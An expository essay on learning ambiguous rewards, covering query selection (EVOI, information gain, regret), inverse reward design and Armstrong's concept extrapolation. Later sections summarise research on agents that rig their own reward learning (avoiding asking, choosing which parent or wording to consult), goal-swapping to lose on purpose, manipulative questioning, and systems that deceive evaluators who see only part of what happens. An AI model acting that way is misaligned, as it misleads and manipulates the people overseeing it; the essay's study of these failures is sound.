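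The last assumption is that one head is right in every case. In the survey example, a smile is the better evidence if a user leaves before the survey appears, but the click may be better if the user smiled only to be polite. No head that relies on one signal gets both cases right. Overall accuracy can also hide such failures. Models that do better on familiar data are commonly found to do better on new data too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) identified coherent groups of new cases where this pattern fails, even though it holds on average. A head could therefore do best on the queried cases and still fail on a category that nobody asked about.

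A later paper, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), addresses the same fully confounded problem by training candidates that fit the labelled data but need not disagree on all the new data. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier used an algorithm also called ACE for the CoinRun agent that handles the moved coin.

### When the candidates are rewards

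Replacing classifiers with reward functions changes the problem, because an agent helps choose the situations it ends up in. A head that misjudges one plan in a thousand would be 99.9% accurate as a classifier. But if it wildly overrates that plan, an agent searching for the highest-scoring plan will choose it every time. A test on typical cases could easily miss the error.

It would therefore be safer to train an agent on each head and ask the person about the agents' behaviour. This also checks whether the heads differ in any way that affects behaviour. *PB²* (2025) found that ordinary ensembles of reward models produced about as little variety in behaviour as using no ensemble. Its method trains a population of agents to behave differently from one another while following the preferences people have expressed so far. People then compare clips of clearly different behaviour, which makes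 the choice less ambiguous.

The ranking of queries needs to change too. Classifier heads all output probabilities between 0 and 1, so the distance between their outputs is a meaningful measure of disagreement. Rewards have no natural zero, so if one head gives every situation ten points more than another, the two always favour the same behaviour, but the DivDis formula would record a large disagreement everywhere. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that in its model, which also estimates how much the reward varies, pairwise comparisons determine neither the zero point nor the scale. It fixes both by collecting judgements of whether individual responses meet a set standard. A simpler fix for choosing queries is to compare which of two clips each head prefers and ignore the raw scores.

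*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why averaging the heads, instead of choosing one, fails when they conflict. If one head gives +1 for passing close to the laptop and another gives −1, the average is zero. An agent trained on that average would be indifferent to passing close to the laptop, which is the behaviour the person needs to decide about.

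Reweighting the heads after each answer avoids some of this. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this for the reward models that steer language models. Its method, HyRe, can add 100 heads to a 2-billion-parameter model while increasing its size by only 0.03%. HyRe gives head k a weight proportional to exp(−Lₖ), where Lₖ is the head's total error on the person's answers. If each wrong answer adds 1 to that error, a head with three more mistakes than another gets about a twentieth of its weight. One mistaken answer from the person therefore only lowers the right head's weight, whereas a strict version space would eliminate that head.

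With as few as five labelled comparisons for each kind of task, HyRe outperformed the best existing reward models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a standard test. It also raised accuracy by 20% across 32 tasks that involved adapting to particular preferences. These results are the closest evidence that a few answers can select among learned rewards. However, HyRe relies on random differences between its heads, while DivDis trains its heads to differ. HyRe also can't recover a preference that no combination of its heads expresses.

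One experiment shows this limit. When people's answers favoured harmless replies over helpful ones, HyRe raised accuracy on comparisons of harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7%. Fully retraining the model on such comparisons gave 73.3%, so probably none of the heads was close to the reading that favours harmlessness.

DivDis also ranks questions without regard to their consequences. Two reward heads may disagree most about a situation that the agent will never reach, or about one where it has only one option. An answer about either situation could identify the better head without changing what the agent does next.

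## Asking only when the answer would change the decision

An agent can rank queries by how much it expects each answer to improve its decision, and so avoid questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does.

Decision theorists developed a measure of this in the 1960s, the expected value of information. Let R(a) be the reward for action a, which can be a single move or a whole plan. For a query q with possible answers y,

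EVOI(q) = Σ_y P(y) maxₐ E[R(a) | y] − maxₐ E[R(a)].

The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is the expected reward of the agent's best action once it has the answer, averaged over the answers it might get, minus the expected reward of the best action it could choose now. The EVOI is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. If asking reduces reward by c, the agent should ask when the EVOI is greater than c and otherwise act.

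Many query methods use information gain instead, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the reward:

IG(q) = H(R) − Σ_y P(y) H(R | y).

The formula for the entropy of the agent's beliefs, H(R) = −Σ P(R) log₂ P(R), does not include actions. The entropy is 0 bits when the agent is certain of one candidate and 1 bit when two are equally likely.

### An answer that carries information but has no value

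Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely. The first scores action A at 10 and action B at 0, and the second does the reverse. Both score a compromise, C, at 7. A and B each have an expected score of 5, so an agent that can't ask should choose C.

If a person can say for certain which candidate they mean, the agent picks A or B accordingly and scores 10. That is 3 more than it would score with C, so the answer is worth 3. If the answer is right 80% of the time, the action it favours has an expected score of 8, so the answer is worth 1. If it is right only 60% of the time, that action's expected score is 6, so the agent chooses C whatever the person says and the answer is worth nothing.

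| How often the answer is right | Information gain | Best expected score afterwards | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 8 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 7 | 0 |

In this example both measures rank the three answers in the same order, but *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that they can rank questions in opposite orders, and that choosing questions by information gain can lose almost all of the available value. The paper is about computer search, where the "questions" are calculations, but the proof applies equally to questions for people.

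The proof uses two independent unknowns with unequal stakes. Suppose a coffee robot's owner is equally likely to want the cup's handle on the left or the right, and a wrong guess lowers the reward by 0.01. There is also a 10% chance that the owner minds the robot passing close to the laptop, and a wrong guess either way lowers the reward by 1. Asking about the handle yields 1 bit and asking about the laptop yields only 0.47 bits, so a robot that maximises information gain would ask about the handle. But asking about the handle raises the expected reward by 0.005, while asking about the laptop raises it by 0.1, which is twenty times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the penalty for a wrong handle guess approaches zero.

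Information gain does limit how valuable an answer can be. Tuisov shows that an answer carrying I units of information, measured with natural logarithms, is worth at most L√(I/2), where L is the largest possible loss. For the 60% answer above, that limit is about 1. Information gain equals the answer's value when the agent's final task is to state a probability for each candidate and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Information gain therefore suits someone who wants to know the reward without a particular decision in mind.

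Information gain is also easier to compute than the expected value of information (EVOI). In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) study systems that recommend products. They point out that often only a small part of what a system could learn about a user affects its recommendation, which favours EVOI. But to calculate a question's EVOI, the system has to find the best recommendation after every possible answer, and a catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs to ask about. Their method instead designs an ideal pair of imaginary items and then substitutes the nearest real ones.

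They also build on an earlier theorem, which shows that if users answer without error, replacing the items in a question with the items the system would recommend after each answer never lowers the question's value. By this reasoning, the agent in the example should ask the person to choose between A and B, the two actions it might take next.

### Armstrong's measure of splintering

Armstrong's measure of how badly a reward has splintered is closely related to EVOI. Give each candidate reward rᵢ a weight wᵢ, and let m(r) be the highest expected score that any policy can achieve under r. The measure is

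Σᵢ wᵢ m(rᵢ) − m(Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ).

The first term is the weighted average of the best achievable scores under each candidate. The second is the best score a single policy can achieve under the weighted mixture of candidates. In the example, the first term is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the second is 7, because C is the best action under the mixture. The measure is therefore 10 − 7 = 3, the same as the value of an answer that is certain.

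This is always true if the weights add up to 1, because they can then serve as probabilities. The first term is then the expected score of an agent that is about to learn which candidate is right, and the second is the expected score of an agent that has to act without asking. Armstrong's weights favour candidates that are simple and fit the labelled data closely, but they don't have to add up to 1. A designer should divide each weight by their total, since otherwise doubling every weight would double the measure without changing the ambiguity.

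The measure is zero when one policy is best under every candidate, as when more smiles always mean more "happy" clicks. It also caps the value of every question about the reward, because the most an answer can do is identify the right candidate. If the measure is 0.1 and asking lowers the reward by 0.2, the agent needn't look for a good question. When the measure is large, Armstrong would have the agent ask about candidates that each fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together.

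Both EVOI and Armstrong's measure require the candidates' scores to be in comparable units. Adding ten points to every score under one candidate makes no difference, because both terms rise equally. But if the first candidate's scores were a hundred times as large, so that A, B and C scored 1,000, 0 and 700, the agent would prefer A to the compromise before asking anyone, only because that candidate's scores are larger. Information gain avoids this problem as long as the change of units doesn't affect the predicted answers.

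### Active Inverse Reward Design

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a designer, Alice, who is writing a reward function for an agent that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. When her reward function counts only price, the agent picks a $6 flight. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about red-eyes because the agent never wrongly picked one in training. The agent then buys a cheap red-eye from the next set of flights.

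Alice's finished reward function shows that the $7 flight is the best in the training set, but not how much she minds flying overnight. The method therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to buying the $6 red-eye and the other to buying an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't book either while the $7 flight is available, but she chooses the function that favors the $8 flight, which shows that she would pay extra to avoid a red-eye.

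If a designer who never makes mistakes chooses from a menu of ten reward functions, they can give only ten answers, each identifying their favourite. Asking them to choose from menus of two can reveal their complete ranking of the ten functions, out of more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

After each choice, the system updates its probabilities, assuming that Alice tends to pick the reward function whose behaviour in training she prefers. It then offers the menu with the greatest information gain, without calculating whether the answer would change a decision. This is an advantage here because the answer matters only for flights the agent hasn't seen yet. The agent already buys the right flight in training, so the EVOI of the red-eye question would be zero if that were the only decision at stake.

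A designer could use the expected value of information (EVOI) by averaging it over the situations the agent may meet later, but that requires forecasting them, and rival extensions of a reward cause trouble in situations the designer didn't foresee. Choosing questions by information gain requires no such forecast, though the agent may then ask about distinctions that never affect its decisions.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and navigating a 10-by-10 grid. Most experiments started with a million candidates for the true reward. They measured how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour in 100 new environments. Small random menus did better than a menu of every reward function after as few as five queries, although larger menus did better at first. Menus chosen by information gain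 did better than random ones, and their advantage grew over time, probably because a random menu rarely addresses the little uncertainty that remains.

In another version, the designer sets the weight of one or a few features while the system fixes the others. This can be easier than comparing two reward functions that differ in many ways at once. It also worked when the true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features, even though the reward functions in the queries included none.

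These results probably overstate how well the method works. No real designers took part, and the simulated ones made errors at exactly the rate that the system assumed. The researchers also assumed that people choose as accurately from a large menu as from a small one.

### Asking about the rewards that affect the worst case

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) choose questions by their bearing on the decision without assigning probabilities to the candidates. Their reward function is a table with an entry for each action in each state, and the agent knows only an upper and a lower bound for each entry. The regret of a policy π under a reward r is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for r. If V(π, r) is the policy's expected score, the agent chooses the policy that achieves

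min over π of max over r of [m(r) − V(π, r)],

where r ranges over every reward within the bounds. In the earlier example, A and B can each fall short by 10, while C can fall short by only 3. The agent therefore chooses C, however likely either candidate is.

The system asks whether an entry is at least b, where b is halfway between the entry's bounds, so either answer halves the gap between them. To choose the entry, it compares its current policy with the rival policy that would beat it by the most in the worst case. It multiplies each entry's gap by how often one of these two policies uses that entry, and asks about the entry with the largest product. A wide gap doesn't matter if neither policy uses the entry.

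On 20 random problems with 50 entries each, the system reduced worst-case regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. At the end, the combined width of the bounds was still 67.8% of its original value. Always asking about the widest gap reduced that width to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, the regret-based system asked about only 12% of the 900 entries and brought regret almost to zero in 200 questions.

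The agent can safely leave so much unknown only while its options stay the same. If a new route opens up for a coffee robot, an entry it had no reason to ask about may now matter, and the robot would have to recalculate its regret and perhaps ask again.

The method also assumes that the agent knows how actions change the world and that every answer is correct. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, so Regan and Boutilier suggest turning each question into a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, a standard technique in decision analysis.

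### Trials with drivers and language models

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) tested EVOI with 22 people and a simulated car on a crowded highway. The car wasn't given each person's preferences about speed, lanes and following distance. If it came up behind a slower car with no room to move left, an impatient driver might want to overtake on the right, while a patient one might prefer to slow down. The answer to a question at that point could therefore change what the car did.

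When the car asked only if the EVOI passed a threshold, it asked 8.2 questions on average, and its speed differed from the person's preferred speed by 7.9%. Another version asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action. It asked 10.3 questions, and its speed was off by 14.7%. People also rated the EVOI car higher for asking at important moments. But most of the other car's questions repeated the one it had just asked, so a simple rule against repetition might have removed part of the difference. The researchers also set the threshold by hand to get a suitable number of questions, instead of deriving it from the burden of an interruption, which is hard to measure.

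In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents built on language models. The model assigns probabilities to the things a user might want and considers several questions. For each question, it predicts the possible answers and estimates how each would change its probabilities and the value of its best action. It asks the question with the highest EVOI if that value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking.

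The experiments tested the 2025 models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a medical condition, predicting which flight a user would choose, and shopping online from a vague request. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal only 1, so more was at stake in the medical task. In one medical example, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence would have ended the interview after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis. The agent using expected value of information (EVOI) estimated the value of another question at 0.70, above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, and continued to question 13. In an animal example, the EVOI agent stopped after eight questions with the right guess, while the confidence rule needed 17.

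Dong and colleagues report that their EVOI method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when the cost per question is low, asking many questions can score slightly higher. On the animal and medical tasks combined, GPT-4.1 with EVOI scored 14.14 out of 20 at a cost of 0.01 per question. The best confidence rule scored 11.49, and asking a fixed number of questions, up to 20 per game, scored 14.40. At a cost of 0.05, EVOI scored highest with 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number.

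The method also did worse when the penalty for each question was larger. With Gemini, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05, while the best alternative scored 3.65. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than an agent that never asked. An agent with accurate probabilities can't expect to do worse by following the EVOI rule than by never asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Its probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals.

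Ambiguous requests and ambiguous learned rewards are related but different problems. Someone who says "book a flight to London" usually knows when they want to leave and just hasn't mentioned it, so supplying the date completes that one task. A learned reward can be ambiguous even after a person has said everything they can think of, because they may never have considered the situation where the candidates differ. A wrong extension can also affect every later decision the agent makes.

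The flight task comes closest to a learned reward. Each user had a hidden reward function over eight features, such as price and airline, and the model saw five of their past choices. With EVOI, GPT-4.1 earned the same average reward with about 1.5 questions as with four fixed questions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) directly compares EVOI with information gain. In one test, GPT-5.4-mini answered ambiguous factual questions from users simulated by a language model. An agent that chose its clarifying questions by information gain and one that kept asking until its uncertainty fell to a set level both gave answers about as good as the EVOI agent's, but they asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. In a second test, agents planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for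 non-dairy milk. The EVOI agent satisfied about half of the preferences, almost the same as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

Their agent also considers acting first and letting the user correct it. When users could correct its answers, a smaller model using this method asked less often, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they tested. Acting first is sensible when the mistake is a wrong answer on a screen, but a robot shouldn't have to spill coffee on a laptop to learn that the laptop matters.

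### Where the calculation can mislead

Most of these systems calculate the value of each question as if they had to act immediately after the answer. In the A, B, C example, one answer that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. Two independent answers that agree raise the favoured candidate's probability to 69%, just below the 70% needed to abandon C. Three that agree raise it to 77%, and the expected score of A or B to 7.7. All three agree 28% of the time, so together they are worth 0.2. Asking all three would subtract only 0.15 from the score, at 0.05 per question, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would never ask the first.

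An agent could avoid this by planning whole sequences of questions. Vendrov and colleagues note that this is possible in principle but use the simpler one-step calculation, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe their estimate as myopic. The car in the study by Myers and colleagues also ignores later questions, so it undervalues its future prospects. But it scores each action as if it will know the driver's preferences from the next step onwards, which has the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that the two errors may partly cancel out, though they haven't proved it. Information gain assigns at least some value to a first step of this kind, 0.03 bits in the example.

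EVOI also depends on the agent's initial probabilities. If the agent gives the first candidate a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5, A has an expected score of 9.9, and an answer that removes all doubt seems to be worth only 0.1. If asking costs 0.2, the agent won't ask. If the second candidate is actually right, the agent will keep choosing A and scoring 0, because it was too confident to ask the question that would have corrected it. The regret-based method avoids this problem, since A can still fall short by 10, but it takes a far-fetched candidate as seriously as a likely one.

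No choice of probabilities helps if the right candidate reward isn't on the list. Suppose a CoinRun agent's only candidates are "be at the wall" and "go right". Running to the end of the level is best under both, so EVOI and Armstrong's measure are both zero for every question, even though the person wanted the coin. Mindermann and colleagues produced a milder version of this failure on purpose. They limited their system to rewards that were simple weighted sums of features, when the true reward was not one. The system ended up with little uncertainty about the reward, but its agent performed badly in new environments.

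They also note that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addresses this by asking new questions about groups of environments that the agent encounters during deployment. In the meantime, the agent avoids actions whose reward is uncertain. In simulation, it adapted quickly when new features appeared, but it received each feature as a ready-made measurement and had to learn only the weight. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues go further by having a language model propose new candidates as the conversation continues. This makes an omission less likely, but the model may still never propose what the user wants.

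Even with a complete list, the agent has to predict, for each candidate, how a person who had it in mind would answer. It can allow for mistakes in those answers, but it still assumes that the person has one of the candidates in mind before it asks. Someone facing a situation they have never considered may form a view only in response to the question.

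## The case that some questions cannot be settled by asking

A query is useful only if the reply is evidence about what the person wants. Stuart Armstrong expects this to stop being true as AI systems become more capable. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he calls asking the human a "practical stopgap" for current systems and says the approach will ultimately fail. In his view, a system should ask people questions early on to learn how they extend their own concepts. Later it will meet situations that people can't judge, and it will have to extend the reward on its own.

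Asking can fail because the person lacks a fact that the agent has, because the concept in the question is too vague to cover the case, or because how the agent asks the question determines the answer. In the first case, there is an answer that the person doesn't know yet. In the other two, there may be no answer until somebody decides on one, and most query methods don't allow for that possibility. In the earlier CoinRun example, one reply raised a candidate's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and would have done so even if the person had no view and picked at random.

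### When the person lacks a fact

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and approved. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens always produces a system that makes its performance look better than it is, gives up some performance to make a good impression, or both.

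Lang and Forré propose modelling what the person believes, and treating the rating as a judgement of the behaviour they think they saw instead of the real one. Praise for the hand in front of the ball would then count as praise for grasping, because the person believed the hand was grasping the ball.

In their model, each behaviour ξ has features, such as "valid code" or "security flaw", and λ_ω(ξ) is the strength of feature ω. The person values that feature at R(ω), so the true score of the behaviour is

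G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) R(ω).

But people rate what they think they saw. If ε_ω(o) is the strength of the feature that the person perceives in an example o, the rating is

G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) R(ω).

A system trying to work out the true scores from λ, ε and all the ratings can't distinguish the values R from R + R′ if Σ_ω ε_ω(o) R′(ω) = 0 for every example the person rated, because adding R′ changes none of the ratings. The remaining ambiguity is the set of all changes that such an R′ could make to the true scores. It disappears if each possible behaviour's features are a weighted sum of the features the person perceived in the rated examples.

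Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who rates four blocks of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. The ratings show how much the evaluator values validity and simplicity and dislikes syntax errors. But the evaluator never believes that any of the code has a security flaw, so the ratings are consistent with any value they might place on such flaws, including a positive one. A system that learned from these ratings could reward security flaws.

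Adding one more example, a valid block with a flaw that the person does notice, removes the ambiguity. Suppose that validity is worth 2 to the person and a flaw is worth −5. They give 2 to the block whose flaw they missed and −3 to the new block. From the difference, the system can infer that a flaw is worth −5 and that the first block should also have scored −3, even though the person still doesn't know about the first flaw. An agent can sometimes learn how a person values a feature they missed by asking about an easier case in which the same feature is visible.

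To do this, the system has to know what the person overlooked. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the person is enough if it can reproduce every combination of true scores and ratings that the correct model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, but report no experiments. Their theory also assumes the person has a fixed value for every feature before anyone asks a question. That assumption is reasonable for security flaws, but less so when people haven't settled what the feature is.

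### When the concept does not reach the case

Some concepts extend to new cases in only one sensible way, as when a car in a new colour is still a car, but others have several natural extensions. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which originally meant how hot or cold something feels. Physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, but the sensation of heat is just as direct an extension of the old concept. Nothing that people meant by "hot" in earlier centuries shows which of the two is the real one.

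People can use a descriptive word in both of its meanings, but a reward requires choosing one. Armstrong asks whether people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, are truly happy. If the definition of happiness leaves them out, an AI that maximises happiness has no reason to protect their happiness and may sacrifice it for something else.

He also considers how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. He regards the question as undefined, with several possible answers, for anyone who hasn't worked it out. More facts about the painting wouldn't settle it, just as more medical facts couldn't settle whether an early transplant patient was "dead".

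A person who is unsure how to answer a question lacks only information if, given every relevant fact and plenty of time, they would give the same answer however they were asked. If their answer would still depend on the phrasing, they have no settled answer to discover.

Armstrong doesn't conclude that extending values is hopeless. He points out that "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women, which the men who wrote the phrase had not intended. He also thinks people built the idea of legal equality out of many conflicting feelings about fairness, and might have built a different idea from the same feelings. If so, a good extension of a value can be partly an invention, and an agent that asked an eighteenth-century voter about it would not have found it already formed in the voter's mind.

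### When the question determines the answer

In 1950, only 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers began by asking whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues that a few people had firm views about press freedom or national security, while most had mild views about both, and the first question made one of them more prominent. For more than a third of the public, it makes little sense to ask which answer was the true one.

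Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of similar findings. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. They express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing an option can itself raise a person's opinion of it, most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. People facing a situation for the first time usually have weak or uncertain preferences about it, so an agent that asks may create the preference it records.

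Armstrong develops this into an argument about agents that choose their own questions. Suppose an agent can ask either q₁, which would produce data D₁, or q₂, which would produce D₂, and that D₁ and D₂ imply very different rewards. If the agent can predict both results, it is close to choosing its own reward and getting a person to approve it.

Showing the agent examples of manipulative and honest questions, so that it learns to ask the honest kind, may not prevent manipulation, because people have to label the examples and their labels are answers too. An agent that can steer people's answers about happiness may also be able to steer their answers about manipulation. Armstrong thinks that a sufficiently capable agent eventually has nothing left to learn from people, because it either already knows what they could tell it or knows that it could have got them to say the opposite.

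An agent's ability to predict a person's answer is a problem only when different honest questions would produce opposite answers, because by choosing the question the agent makes a decision that people think is theirs. If every honest question would produce the same answer, predicting it merely saves the person some time.

The data may not show that a person's answers depend on how the question is asked. *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* describes a hypothetical person who answers "death" to a seductive question and "cake" to a dull one. One reward function fits both replies perfectly. It values killing in worlds where the agent asked the seductive question, and cake in worlds where it asked the dull one. An agent with this reward would ask whichever question led to the easier task.

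### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the argument. It studies agents that learn a reward while pursuing it. The learning process is a rule that gives each reward R a probability P(R | h) after the agent's complete history h of actions and observations.

The process is uninfluenceable if the world determines the reward and the agent can only find out which world it is in. In symbols, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) that depend on the environment μ alone, such that

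P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift the reward it expects to learn. It is unriggable if the average learned reward,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point in the history onwards. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still leave the agent some influence.

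An example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the goal that parent names. Success as a banker is easy and scores 10, while success as a doctor scores 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | What decides the career | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same, with even odds of "banker" or "doctor" | The parents' shared view | Uninfluenceable |
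| Independent of each other, each with even odds | The choice of parent, whenever they differ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother certain to say "banker", father certain to say "doctor" | The choice of parent | Riggable |

When the parents' answers are independent, each career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right goal depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about that world determines the reward independently of that choice.

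Influence of this kind can reverse a goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. With or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a White victory or a Black victory, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the swap, because losing a game on purpose is easier than winning one.

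With a riggable process, the agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both rewards. A child who knows that she will say "banker" still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. The child gives up a point to get the easier goal, even though doing so lowers the score under either goal.

An agent can also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues used a small grid with money one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, and a parent on either side. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the agent asks nobody, its reward is the average of the rewards for the two careers, so walking to the money scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. When both parents would say "doctor", asking the nearer one and fetching the stethoscope scores only 0.7. The trained agent avoided both parents and took the money,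 which scored −0.1 under the correct reward.

The expected value of information can't be negative if an answer reveals a reward that is already fixed. In the grid, asking changes the reward the agent will receive, so the answer can lower the agent's score, which gives it a reason to avoid the answer. Replacing the two parents with two wordings of the same question gives Armstrong's choice between q₁ and q₂.

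### Extending the reward without an answer

If people can't supply the answer, an agent has to extend the reward without it. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tested this on a small scale with its ACE agent. After ordinary CoinRun training with the coin at the far right, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, receiving no reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin.

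Armstrong and colleagues then tested four agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The best result therefore depended on asking. The answer was a choice between two images, each showing a moment that scored highly under one of the candidate rewards. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the selected reward. Without an answer, ACE improved on ordinary training by about 6 percentage points, and the answer added about 6 more.

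Averaging worked in this game because an agent can pursue both goals at once, picking up the coin on its way to the wall. CoinRun also has a definite intended goal, so the experiment is evidence that an agent can find the right candidate in new data, not that it can cope when no candidate is right. Armstrong considers finding the candidate the bigger challenge. In the interview, he says that once an AI is hesitating between making people happy and making videos of happy people, most of the problem is solved.

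The evidence is hard to assess because the company disclosed little of the method. The paper calls the algorithm proprietary and explains only that it uses unlabelled data and trains several different hypotheses, not how it arrives at its two candidates. Kahn (2023), in a *Fortune* article, reports that a patent was pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many new levels. Kahn also writes that ACE tests its hypotheses against the new data until one fits. But in the paper, a human's answer determines which candidate is used, and the researchers leave automatic selection to later work. They give no score for an agent trained on the new levels with the true reward, so it is unclear how close 71.70% is to the best possible score.

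### Replies and their limits

An agent could ask about principles instead of asking about each strange case. This works well for principles that almost everyone shares. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, imagines a candidate that fits all his past behaviour but says he wants a high bank balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong replies that most people would say they don't want their values to reverse for no reason, and that one such answer counts against a whole family of candidates.

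Contested moral principles can be as unstable as judgements about cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. One pair consisted of two versions of the trolley problem, one in which diverting the train towards one person saves five people and one in which pushing someone into its path saves them. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also changed which principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harming someone as a means of saving others from harming them as a side effect.

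The order shifted different principles for philosophers and non-philosophers. It also affected judgements about diverting the train more than judgements about pushing someone, so some views seem firmer than others. An agent could look for the firm ones by asking the same question in several ways and trusting only the answers that stay the same. That would take more questions and still leave the unstable cases unresolved.

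Another reply is to give people the missing facts and time to think before they answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment (2025)* uses a language model to guide users through a dialogue about their values. The paper accepts that people in new situations often form preferences rather than recalling ones they already have, and it cites consumer research in which reflection led to more stable statements of preference. This approach may be enough if the person lacked only information.

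Reflection doesn't reliably remove the influence of wording, though. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions and descriptions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions and the wait reduced neither the effect of the order of the cases nor the effect of describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost. These effects were no smaller among people who reported expertise on the issue or a stable opinion beforehand. Expertise in these puzzles is a much stronger test of reflection than a 15-second wait, which is a weak one.

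An agent that supplies facts also has to select them. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that asks, "Shall I move six cm to the right?" The question is usually pointless, but vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. To mention the cat, the robot must already know that people care about cats. The less it knows about people's values, the worse it will be at choosing what to tell them.

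A designer might instead accept a range of permissible answers. People could disagree about the value of the *Mona Lisa* without any of them wanting a world without art or without people, so an agent may not need an exact figure. It could take only actions that are acceptable under every permissible answer, but no such action exists when the answers directly conflict. Some decisions also don't allow a range, since a police officer either arrests the transplant surgeon or doesn't. Somebody also has to decide which answers are permissible. If the agent asks people where the limits are, the wording of its questions may also change the limits they give.

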